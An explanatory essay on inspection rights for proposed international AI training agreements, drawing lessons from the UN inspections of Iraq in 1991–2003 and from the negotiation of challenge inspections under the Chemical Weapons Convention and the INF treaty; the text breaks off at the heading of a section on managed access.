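# Inspection access for AI agreements: unconditional access imposed on Iraq compared with negotiated challenge inspections and complementary access

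## What a right of inspection consists of

A right of inspection is a legal power to send people into another state's territory to check whether that state is keeping an agreement. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons contain such rights. No treaty yet limits the training of artificial intelligence, but researchers have proposed several, most of which depend on inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that seven include on-site inspectors and six include inspections that one party can demand of another.

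Any right of inspection is tested when a government suspects that a rival is carrying out a forbidden training run in a building the rival has never reported. Who may enter the building, how soon, and what may they see inside?

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. The data centers relevant here hold AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of machine learning. Analysts often measure a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development large-scale when it occupies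 thousands of high-end chips for several months. A site is declared if the state has reported it under an agreement, and undeclared if it has not.

### What outsiders can learn without entering

States already monitor each other with their own satellites, signals interception and other remote methods, which arms-control negotiators call "national technical means". None of these needs the other side's permission.

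Satellites reveal more about larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and an installation with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container.

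The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a classifier built on public data. But nobody was trying to hide those four. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

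Whether small sites matter depends on how much computation an agreement allows in a training run. Four of the eight proposals set a numerical ceiling: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40 percent of that, so a thousand H100s would finish 10²⁴ operations in about a month. At the strictest ceiling, a state could therefore break the agreement within weeks in a building that no satellite analyst would pick out. At the loosest, even 10,000 chips would need about eight years, so a violator in a hurry would have to build a very large site. Splitting the work would weaken this constraint somewhat, because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out, several medium-sized sites (of 5,000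 chips each, say) might carry out one large run together.

Sales records are of limited help. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips with no known owner.

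Locating a data center is also easier than determining its use, a step that Baker and colleagues describe as a large leap, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer users' questions. Measurements of power draw, heat and network traffic taken from the perimeter can give some clues, according to the draft treaty and commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings and similar outside measurements would suffice against a well-resourced state that is trying to deceive.

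Declarations fill part of the gap, but only the state's own word stands behind them. Baker and colleagues break the job into four checks:

- that the declared models and their outputs came from the computation the state claims;
- that those models, with their data and code, have the properties the rules require;
- that known data centers did no unreported work;
- that no hidden data centers exist.

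A state that intends to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest. Excellent monitoring of declared sites is therefore of little use if nobody can inspect undeclared ones.

Inspectors could do some of this work now. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to keep declared chips from being removed unnoticed. To learn what the chips have been computing, inspectors would also need a registry of the chips' activity and a way to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. If these checks support the registry, the data center's operator can argue that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. The rerunning has to happen on computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection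 as deployable today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than hope to find secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten add that, if tracking of new chips worked perfectly, the search for hidden capacity would matter only when an agreement begins. This seems right, but tracking new chips doesn't cover those already in circulation, which are the ones a suspicious government would ask to see.

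### Six features of an inspection right

Three organizations have carried out or prepared for inspections of this kind. The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to oversee the disarmament of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

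Six features determine how useful a right of inspection is: what triggers an inspection, who can stop it, how much notice the inspected state gets, which places the right covers, what the state may withhold, and what follows a refusal. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards agreement, its standard contract with a state that has no nuclear weapons, is a convenient example. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the agreement's model text.

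Most inspections under that agreement are routine and need no suspicion, and the text limits their number and intensity to the minimum that effective checking requires. Other rights depend on an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another member. Members should first try to clear up doubts by talking, but the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* states that this does not take away the right to request an inspection.

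Either the inspected state or a council of members may have the power to stop an inspection. A council's rules may require a vote to approve the inspection (an approving vote) or let it go ahead unless the council votes to stop it (a blocking vote). The choice determines which side must assemble a majority, so a divided council prevents the inspection under the first rule and allows it under the second. The ordinary nuclear agreement also allows a special inspection, an extra visit for when routine information is not enough. The IAEA must consult the state first, and it obtains access to additional places "in agreement with the State", with a separate procedure for disputes. The state also has a less visible check on inspections, because the IAEA proposes each inspector by name and the state has 30 days to accept or decline.

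The ordinary agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine visits to the most sensitive plants and stores, such as those holding plutonium, and at least a week's notice for other sites. The agency may make some routine visits unannounced, by random selection, but whenever practicable it should tell the state in which general periods to expect inspectors. Some rules count notice only up to the inspectors' arrival in the country, and they may need days more to reach the building. A data center operator could hardly remove ten thousand chips unnoticed in a few days, but can halt a computation and delete its records in much less time.

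Ordinary nuclear safeguards are most limited in what they cover. Under the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, routine inspections are confined to the accounting records and to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have specified beforehand, which cannot include a building the state has not reported. States later agreed to widen the IAEA's reach through complementary access, a short-notice right to visit further places. Challenge inspections go further on paper. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that they can take place at any facility on a member's territory, declared or undeclared.

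No state will let foreign inspectors read everything on a sensitive site, so rules on withholding are needed to make entry tolerable. The usual approach is managed access, which lets the inspected state hide unrelated secrets while inspectors can still answer the question that brought them. Under the chemical weapons rules described in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a state may remove papers from offices, drape covers over equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of visiting all of them. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

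Inspectors at a chemical plant lose little when its computers are logged off, because samples from pipes and drums can show whether the plant is complying. In a data center, most of the evidence is on the computers, alongside the model weights and code that the owner most wants to protect. Managed access there would need different tools, many of which do not exist yet.

A state can keep inspectors from seeing a violation by refusing them entry. Baker and colleagues mention two remedies. Other states can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make refusal itself a violation. The presumption can be wrong, because a state may refuse in order to protect unrelated military secrets in the building. Generous managed access makes the presumption fairer, since a state that could have covered its secrets but still refused entry has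 less of an excuse.

A right of inspection can be strong on five of these features and still fail because of the sixth. Permission to enter any building in the country is of little use if a hostile council must approve each visit, or if the notice is long enough for the state to wipe the machines. Anytime-anywhere access, the extreme case, is a right to inspect any place at any moment, with no lawful ground for the inspected state to refuse or delay. Even this right does not settle what happens if the state refuses unlawfully.

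### Two legal routes

Inspectors can get a right of entry without the inspected state's agreement only if some authority can bind that state. In practice that authority is the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. The Council first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, and military action under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. Article 41 does not mention inspections, but its list of measures is open-ended, and Article 29 lets the Council create the subsidiary bodies it needs. All members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter's general bar on intervening in a state's domestic affairs does not prevent enforcement under Chapter VII, which Article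 2 exempts from the bar.

Imposed access rests on a decision by the UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. In resolutions 687 and 707 of 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give inspectors such access. A decision of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute does not have to abstain from votes under Chapter VII, so the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, could each veto an order to inspect its own data centers.

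Under a treaty, a state agrees to admit inspectors, usually in return for the right to inspect others or for some other benefit. It therefore has a say in all six features before it signs, and it can stay out if it dislikes the result.

Powerful states have used that freedom to accept inspection duties in one treaty and avoid them in another. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the IAEA (2022) summarizes it, each state without nuclear weapons undertakes to accept safeguards on terms it negotiates with the agency. The treaty puts no such duty on the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives all its members the same inspection duties, and all five have joined it. A treaty can therefore lead to inspections in states where the Council cannot impose them, provided those states want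 what the treaty offers.

When a treaty member refuses inspectors, the dispute can end up before the Security Council, the same body that imposed inspections on Iraq. The IAEA checks compliance but has no force of its own. It refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, chiefly, as Baker and colleagues note, by reporting them to the Security Council. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would send a dispute over an American or Chinese data center to a body in which the accused state holds a veto.

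## Iraq: unconditional access ordered by the Security Council, 1991–2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out early in 1991. The ceasefire terms gave UN inspectors a right to enter any site in Iraq. Until the end of 1998, the inspectors and the Iraqi government fought over how far inspectors could use that right in practice. Inspectors came much closer to full access in the winter of 2002–03, when an invasion force was gathering nearby.

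### What the Council demanded in 1991

On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. UNSCOM would then carry out "immediate on-site inspection" of the declared places and of "any additional locations" it designated. The IAEA would inspect nuclear sites on the same basis, and UNSCOM would again designate the undeclared ones.

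Undeclared sites were therefore open to inspection from the start, and Iraq had no say in which sites were chosen. But the Council did not specify how quickly Iraq had to admit inspectors or what it could withhold. Resolution 687 uses the word "unconditionally" to describe how Iraq must agree to disarm and, for nuclear sites, to accept inspection. The word does not describe what inspectors may do once they arrive at a site.

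Iraq formally consented on 6 April, when it notified the UN that it accepted the resolution. The ceasefire could not take effect until it did. But Iraq's army had just lost the war, and the Council had imposed the duties under Chapter VII, so they would have bound Iraq even without its consent. The Council also kept economic leverage, because the embargo on Iraq's exports, chiefly oil, would end only once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament.

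The first refusals came in June. *Decision-making by the Security Council* (Leurdijk and Beernink, 2002) reproduces letters in which UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraqi military authorities kept a nuclear inspection team out of facilities at a designated site on 23 and 25 June, and denied a team immediate access again on 28 June. That week inspectors tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. According to a United Nations chronology, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots into the air to keep the inspectors away. A high-level UN mission went to Baghdad and returned with promises of immediate and unimpeded access, including a right to stop moving vehicles. Inspectors later seized the calutron equipment and supervised its destruction.

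On 15 August 1991 the Council unanimously passed *Resolution 707 (1991)* instead of relying on Iraq's promises. The resolution required Iraq to give inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to every place, record, vehicle and piece of equipment they wished to see. Iraq also had to stop moving or destroying relevant material without UNSCOM's consent, and to let inspectors fly their own aircraft anywhere in the country. The Council called Iraq's conduct a "material breach" of the resolution that had established the ceasefire, which put the ceasefire in question.

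The text of Resolution 707 required Iraq to give inspectors access anywhere, at any time. But the Council did not commit in advance to a penalty for refusal, so each time Iraq refused, the Council's fifteen member governments had to decide again how much it mattered to them.

### Stand-offs over documents, a ministry and aircraft

In September 1991, IAEA inspectors found many documents on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. The inspectors refused to hand over a second set, and Iraq would not let them leave with it, so the team spent four days in the parking lot. The Security Council's president announced that UNSCOM alone could decide which documents were subject to inspection, and threatened enforcement action by Council members. Iraq then let the team leave with the documents.

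A stand-off the following summer lasted longer and produced less. From 6 to 29 July 1992, Iraq kept a team out of the Ministry of Agriculture. UNSCOM had reliable information that the ministry held weapons archives, and the Council's president called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach". When inspectors entered, they found evidence consistent with items having been removed while they waited.

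Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, described the same inspection differently in a 1996 letter included in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). He wrote that he and UNSCOM's chairman had agreed on "an appropriate arrangement" for entry, and that the inspectors had found none of the things they alleged to be there. Finding nothing was consistent with both accounts, because after three weeks inspectors cannot distinguish an innocent building from one that has been cleared out. This is why delay is so useful to a government with something to hide.

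In January 1993 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly its own aircraft into the country. The Council's president warned twice of serious consequences, and on 19 January French, British and American aircraft bombed sites in southern Iraq. Iraq told UNSCOM that its flights could resume. The bombing is the clearest case of force restoring access, though the dispute was also about Iraq sending people into the demilitarized zone on the Kuwaiti border.

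Iraq held out longest against permanent monitoring. The Council approved plans for it in Resolution 715 of October 1991, but Iraq called them unlawful and accepted them only in November 1993. In a joint report that month, UNSCOM and the IAEA used softer language than before, saying they intended to work in "the least intrusive manner consistent with effective monitoring", with due regard for Iraq's concerns about its sovereignty, internal security and dignity. Aziz quoted that passage to them for years afterward.

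### What the inspectors uncovered

Iraq had an ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA throughout the 1980s, but routine inspections under it missed a well-funded nuclear weapons program. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq relied on a surrounding military zone to protect the Tarmiya enrichment plant, which had no visible security of its own, and triple-filtered the air leaving one facility to avoid releasing detectable traces. Routine inspections did not cover such sites, and states later responded with the Additional Protocol, which provides for complementary access.

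With the powers granted in 1991, inspectors eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programs, according to a panel of experts that reviewed the results for the Security Council after inspections had stopped. In its report, sent to the Council with Amorim (1999), *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*, the panel credited the IAEA with a coherent account of the whole nuclear program, from uranium production to experiments on weapon design. The agency had removed all weapon-usable nuclear material by February 1994. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles, and had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agent.

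This is the strongest evidence in favor of imposed access, but entry to buildings explains only part of it. The biological weapons program is a useful test because Iraq denied having one for four years while inspectors were in the country with full legal powers. UNSCOM's own account, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), dates the turning point to late 1994, when analysts reviewed all their information and tried to match the equipment and bacterial growth media Iraq had acquired to their stated uses. This strengthened their suspicion of a factory called Al Hakam. After further inspections and interviews with more than fifty Iraqis, UNSCOM put its conclusions to the government in February 1995. Iraq admitted to an offensive program in July, but admitted to having put the agents into weapons only in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons industries,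 left for Jordan.

So inspectors needed purchase records, information from other governments and a defection as well as the right to enter. That right still mattered a great deal because it let them question staff and return to a suspect plant, and they eventually had Al Hakam blown up.

Kamel's departure also led UNSCOM to a chicken farm where a mass of weapons documents had been hidden since the autumn of 1991. Iraq admitted that weapons plants had given such documents to its security organizations for safekeeping. UNSCOM concluded that the concealment was organized and began requesting access to the sites from which it thought the concealment was run.

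### Sensitive sites, 1996–1997

Until then, most inspections had gone smoothly. Aziz said that 104 teams since the dispute at the Ministry of Agriculture had never asked to enter a headquarters of the kind UNSCOM now wanted to inspect. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, the Special Republican Guard both oversaw the concealment and protected the regime. Iraq therefore had a real security reason to refuse access to the sites that UNSCOM had the strongest grounds to visit.

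UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, sent the Council an hour-by-hour record of the first clash, on 8 March 1996. A team arrived without notice at a building in Baghdad that Iraq identified as the Ministry of Irrigation, and an official refused entry. Iraq offered to let Ekeus's deputy and some diplomats in, but only to confirm that the building was the ministry. UNSCOM declined. The Council met the same day, and its president summoned Iraq's ambassador. Overnight, Iraq declared a normal working day and let the ministry's staff into the building while the inspectors stayed outside. After several telephone calls between Ekeus and Aziz, thirteen inspectors entered about seventeen and a half hours after the team had arrived, with the right to call in more.

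Ekeus said his team got in so soon because the Council was unanimous, but conceded that Iraq might have used the delay to dispose of documents. Aziz replied that this was unrealistic. More than fifty inspectors with sixteen vehicles had surrounded the site, and helicopters had photographed it with only short breaks for fuel. He was probably right about missiles, which the team said it was looking for, but less convincing about documents, which staff could have disposed of without driving out of the site.

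By Aziz's own count, Iraq delayed the same team at three more sites within a week but caused no trouble at nine others. In June it went further, refusing a new team access to four of the six sites the team had designated. The Council responded on 12 June by unanimously passing Resolution 1060, which deplored the refusals and repeated the 1991 demand for "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", but attached no penalty. Iraq turned the inspectors away again the next day.

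The Council then asked Ekeus to go to Baghdad, where he negotiated a deal. Iraq again promised immediate and unconditional access to all sites. In return, UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns", and Ekeus issued special procedures for a small number of sensitive sites belonging to the two Republican Guard forces and three intelligence and security services. Only four inspectors could enter such a site, and Iraq was supposed to freeze all movement inside while they waited. These procedures amounted to managed access, which Iraq obtained through negotiation even though UNSCOM's right of access made no provision for it.

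The arrangement for access to sensitive sites worked badly. In July 1996 Iraq stopped a team on the road to a site, saying the route crossed "presidential areas", and UNSCOM withdrew the team. Aziz then offered a visit to the same site, with him present and outside the normal inspection procedure. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside another sensitive site filmed people moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a river.

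The Council increased the pressure gradually. In June 1997 it suspended its regular reviews of the sanctions and threatened measures against the Iraqi officials responsible for obstructing inspections. In October it threatened to ban those officials from traveling abroad, but China, France, Russia, Egypt and Kenya abstained. Six days later Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM and told them to leave. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Iraq saw the abstentions as an opportunity. The Council then imposed the travel ban unanimously. Iraq expelled the Americans anyway, and UNSCOM pulled out most of its other staff until Russia negotiated their return a week later.

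Iraq complained that the Americans were spies. Ekeus had rejected the charge as baseless in 1996. In March 1999, however, the *Washington Post*, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, reported that US intelligence services had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN inspection teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. The complaint therefore had some substance, but it cannot explain all of Iraq's obstruction, which began in 1991, well before the reported operation. Still, a government that wants to refuse entry has a much better argument once foreign intelligence officers have used inspections as cover.

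By December 1997 Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, was ready to say that the 1996 procedures had failed. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) records that Aziz told him in Baghdad that Iraq now divided its sites into five categories. Inspectors could enter factories and military camps freely. National security sites fell under the special procedures, "except for the most secret rooms". Private homes required the owner's permission, which Iraq said it had no legal authority to request, and Iraq left access to foreign-owned premises for UNSCOM to resolve. Presidential and "sovereign" sites were closed under all circumstances. Butler asked for a list or map of these sites, but Aziz refused because, he said, it would help the United States bomb them.

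Aziz agreed to larger inspection teams at the national security sites, with the number settled case by case, and to let the chief inspector in at once to check that nobody was burning papers. These terms improved on those of 1996 but still restricted the access that Resolution 707 required.

### The presidential sites, 1998

In January 1998 Aziz was still refusing entry to eight presidential sites, and the United States and Britain were preparing to bomb Iraq. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan first sent surveyors to measure the sites. They covered about 31.5 square kilometers in total, roughly a third of it artificial lakes, and one site made up more than half of the area. Iraq let the surveyors enter any building they wished and take 523 photographs. It even asked them to survey a building that had apparently caused a dispute with UNSCOM a few months earlier. Iraq evidently objected less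 to foreigners seeing the palaces than to UNSCOM having the right to inspect them.

Annan then went to Baghdad himself, and on 23 February he and Aziz signed a memorandum of understanding. Iraq again undertook to give "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". For the eight sites, Annan agreed to special procedures:

- A group of inspectors and senior diplomats, under a commissioner whom Annan would appoint, would make the visits.
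- At least two diplomats would accompany each team to observe.
- Iraq would receive notification of each visit and of the size of the team.
- Before entering a particular building, the team would consider any remarks from the Iraqi side, though these could not prevent it from doing its work.

UNSCOM and the IAEA kept the decision on whether and when to inspect. The Council endorsed the memorandum on 2 March in Resolution 1154, warning that any violation of the access duties would have the "severest consequences" for Iraq. Inspectors completed their first entry to all eight sites by 4 April. (The mission had the number UNSCOM 243, which gives some idea of how many teams had gone in since 1991.)

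Although Iraq had lost a war and was under an embargo, it had secured diplomats to accompany inspectors at its palaces and a say in how many people could enter its security headquarters. It had also had months to empty the presidential sites. But Annan opened sites that Iraq had called permanently closed, and he did so without a war. In May, Butler reported that access had improved enough to end the travel ban. The memorandum seems to have been a fair bargain for Annan to make in February 1998, although Resolution 707 was supposed to have made bargaining unnecessary.

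### The end of inspections in December 1998

The improvement did not last. On 18 July inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document on its use of chemical munitions in the 1980s, but they could not keep it. A United Nations document shows that UNSCOM was still asking for it in November, arguing that Iraq had to hand over any paper UNSCOM considered relevant. In August Iraq suspended its cooperation, and on 31 October it ended all UNSCOM activities in the country.

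By this time Iraq had little to gain from giving inspectors access. The Council had promised in 1991 to lift the embargo on exports after disarmament, but the news agency Inter Press Service (1998) judged relief to be a long way off as long as Washington was likely to veto it. Iraqi officials often said that inspectors would always want more, and that inspections were a way to keep sanctions in place indefinitely. This argument was convenient for them, but it was also a reasonable reading of American policy.

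The threat of punishment had also become less consistent. The Washington Institute noted that the Council had not since 1993 found Iraq in "material breach" for obstructing inspectors, and described the Council as divided and increasingly timid. Pressure now came mainly from the United States and Britain. On 14 November, facing an imminent strike, Iraq agreed to unconditional access, and inspectors returned three days later.

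Butler tested the promise with a series of unannounced visits. At the headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party, officials demanded a formal letter stating what the inspectors were looking for, a condition with no basis in Resolution 707. Inspectors did enter the Special Security Organization's building, but Butler said it "had been emptied of any relevant materials" (Inter Press Service, 1998). The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December, shortly before the United States and Britain began four days of missile and air strikes in response to Butler's report. Iraq then announced that the inspectors could not return, and they stayed out for almost four years.

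Force had restored UNSCOM's flights in 1993, but the 1998 strikes ended inspections. Iraq no longer had to admit inspectors to avoid the strikes, since they had already happened, and the embargo looked permanent whether or not it cooperated.

### Resolution 1441 and the inspections of 2002–2003

The Council tried again on 8 November 2002, while the United States was openly preparing to invade. In Resolution 1441 it again accused Iraq of material breach, gave it "a final opportunity" to comply and demanded "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access". The Council had added "unimpeded" to the 1991 wording and expressly included buildings and underground areas in the list of places.

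Two other changes addressed concessions Iraq had won in the 1990s. The Council gave inspectors the right to "private access" to anyone they wished to interview. In 1996 Iraq had insisted on choosing the interviewees and setting guidelines for the interviews, and Ekeus had withdrawn a team over it. The Council also applied the same access rules to presidential sites as to all others, which canceled the special procedures of 1998.

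The resolution warned of "serious consequences", but its supporters disagreed about what would trigger them. China, France and Russia stated jointly that the text excluded "any automaticity in the use of force". Iraq protested that parts of the resolution were contrary to international law but accepted it within a week.

Inspections resumed on 27 November under the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN commission that had replaced UNSCOM. In the first two months inspectors made hundreds of visits, including to Saddam Hussein's palaces, and Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said Iraq had given prompt access. Sanctions and Security (2020) quotes the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, as reporting that the Iraqi authorities had "consistently provided access without conditions and without delay". Iraq had not consistently given earlier inspectors such access to sensitive sites.

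The stronger wording probably deserves only a little of the credit, because Resolution 707 had already covered every place and record in the country. Unlike in 1998, a refusal now looked likely to bring an invasion instead of a few days of bombing. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, written afterwards, supports this reading. UNMOVIC judged the inspections largely successful in disarming Iraq and deterring new weapons work, and noted that Iraq pursued banned missile projects in 1999–2002, when no inspectors were present. But it considered military, political and economic pressure from the Council's permanent members crucial to that success, and warned that an inspected state would probably exploit any split among them. Its former inspectors thought a right to go anywhere at any time was "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections".

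Prompt access did not settle whether Iraq still had banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and claimed it had not fully documented the work, so inspectors could enter every building and still not confirm that nothing was left. UNMOVIC called the task of proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". In March 2003, before the inspectors had finished, the United States and its allies invaded. Their search teams found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

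## Chemical weapons: how the challenge inspection was negotiated and how it would run

While the Security Council was demanding unrestricted access to Iraq, diplomats in Geneva were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would require their own governments to admit inspectors. They worked in the Conference on Disarmament, which then had 39 member states. The challenge inspection was among the hardest parts to settle, and the United States and the Soviet Union nearly swapped positions on it between 1984 and 1987.

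### The American draft of 1984

On 18 April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of the treaty in Geneva. His speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984). Bush said that each member would have to be sure that the others had destroyed their declared stocks and factories and had no undeclared ones. Inspectors stationed at declared sites could confirm the destruction, and the Soviet Union had already said that it would consider admitting permanent teams to the places where it destroyed its stocks. Bush called undeclared sites "our most formidable challenge", because a weapons plant looks much like any other chemical plant and many states could run one in secret.

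Bush's solution was an "open invitation". Every member would be obliged to open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice, and so would have no right to refuse. He expected this to work mainly by deterrence, since a government that cheated would run a constant risk of discovery. He admitted that such openness had a price for every state, including his own, and said the offer went "way beyond what we would have done a few years ago". (The delegates listed for that morning include Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia, who would later run UNSCOM.)

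The Soviet ambassador, Viktor Issraelyan, replied at the same meeting. He listed challenge inspections among the methods Moscow was proposing, but did not say whether a state could refuse one. He also wanted each method tied to a specific activity that the treaty would ban or permit, which is hard to reconcile with a general right to enter government buildings. He promised his government would study the draft, and spent much of his speech accusing the United States and Britain of using verification as an excuse not to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests.

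A Soviet commentary reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive made the sharper objection that the American draft would open the entire Soviet chemical industry to inspection, because the state owned it, but would not cover private American manufacturers. According to the commentary, a journalist asked a State Department spokesman about this the day after Bush's speech and got no coherent answer. The commentary is propaganda, but its objection was based on a fair reading of what Bush had offered. It also pointed out that Western and non-aligned countries with nationalized industries would be exposed in the same way.

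### Moscow accepts in 1987, and Washington retreats on missiles

The Soviet Union gave up its resistance three years later, on 6 August 1987, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that Soviet negotiators would seek to make mandatory challenge inspections legally binding, "sans droit de refus" (without a right of refusal), in the words of the Conference on Disarmament's *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987). The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* described the earlier Soviet refusal to accept mandatory inspections as one of the chief obstacles to a ban.

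Shevardnadze also invited the negotiators to a military site at Shikhany to see standard Soviet chemical weapons and watch mobile equipment destroy them. The United States had issued a similar invitation in 1983 to its destruction plant at Tooele, Utah. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union and all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania declined it.

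By December 1987, according to another Federation of American Scientists publication, the draft convention provided for challenge inspections within 48 hours of a request, with no right of refusal. The superpowers had nearly agreed on paper to anytime-anywhere access, but the US government had already realized in a different negotiation that it did not want to allow such access to its own sites.

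That negotiation concerned Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), the American and Soviet land-based missiles that threatened Europe and Asia. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at what the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls "any time and place". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that few US officials expected the Kremlin to accept the full package. But when Secretary of State George Shultz raised verification in Moscow in April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered more inspection than the United States was prepared for.

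In August the Reagan administration withdrew much of its own demand, proposing to limit sharply the right to send inspectors to a suspected site at short notice and to drop continuous inspection of missile plants. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* gives the main reason as opposition from US intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted no challenge inspections where Soviet visitors might see intelligence-gathering equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections of American sites close to their own sensitive bases. They had grounds for concern, because Shevardnadze's August speech had also called for access to American and Soviet military installations in third countries.

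Officials also gave a secondary reason, that a total ban on these missiles would make a secret force much harder to maintain. The March plan would have left each side with 100 warheads outside Europe, and the factories and repair shops for the permitted missiles could have served hidden ones too. In July Moscow had agreed to give up the missiles everywhere, so those plants would have to close.

The American demand of March may have been a bluff. Allied objections had delayed the verification package before Washington presented it, so the administration knew that its allies disliked parts of it. It went ahead although few officials expected full acceptance, and a government risks little by demanding access that the other side is likely to refuse. But Washington had accused the Soviets of violating earlier treaties, and the worldwide ban did reduce the need to search for hidden missiles. Officials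 may have sincerely wanted the inspections and changed their minds once they had to plan for Soviet inspectors.

Moscow accepted the less strict version. Its spokesman, Gennadi Gerasimov, welcomed the changed American position, and Time quoted him telling reporters that diplomats in Geneva could now solve "all these problems". Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December. A US government summary held by the Reagan Library lists resident inspectors at key missile assembly plants and short-notice inspections at INF-related sites, for the three years of reductions and ten years afterwards. It lists no right to search anywhere else. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, by the National Security Archive's figures, so they did not need a right to search anywhere in order to disarm on a large scale. But missiles are easier to count than chemicals and need specialized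 factories.

Western agencies worried about secrets unrelated to the weapons under negotiation, while the Soviet Union complained in 1984 about unequal exposure. Shevardnadze was still insisting in 1987 that there could be no complete trust without complete reciprocity. States without large arsenals had a different concern. Speaking after Shevardnadze, the Argentine ambassador warned that strict controls could hamper peaceful chemical industry, although lax ones would leave states insecure. He nevertheless praised the draft because, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would put all members under the same inspection rules.

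### The move to managed access

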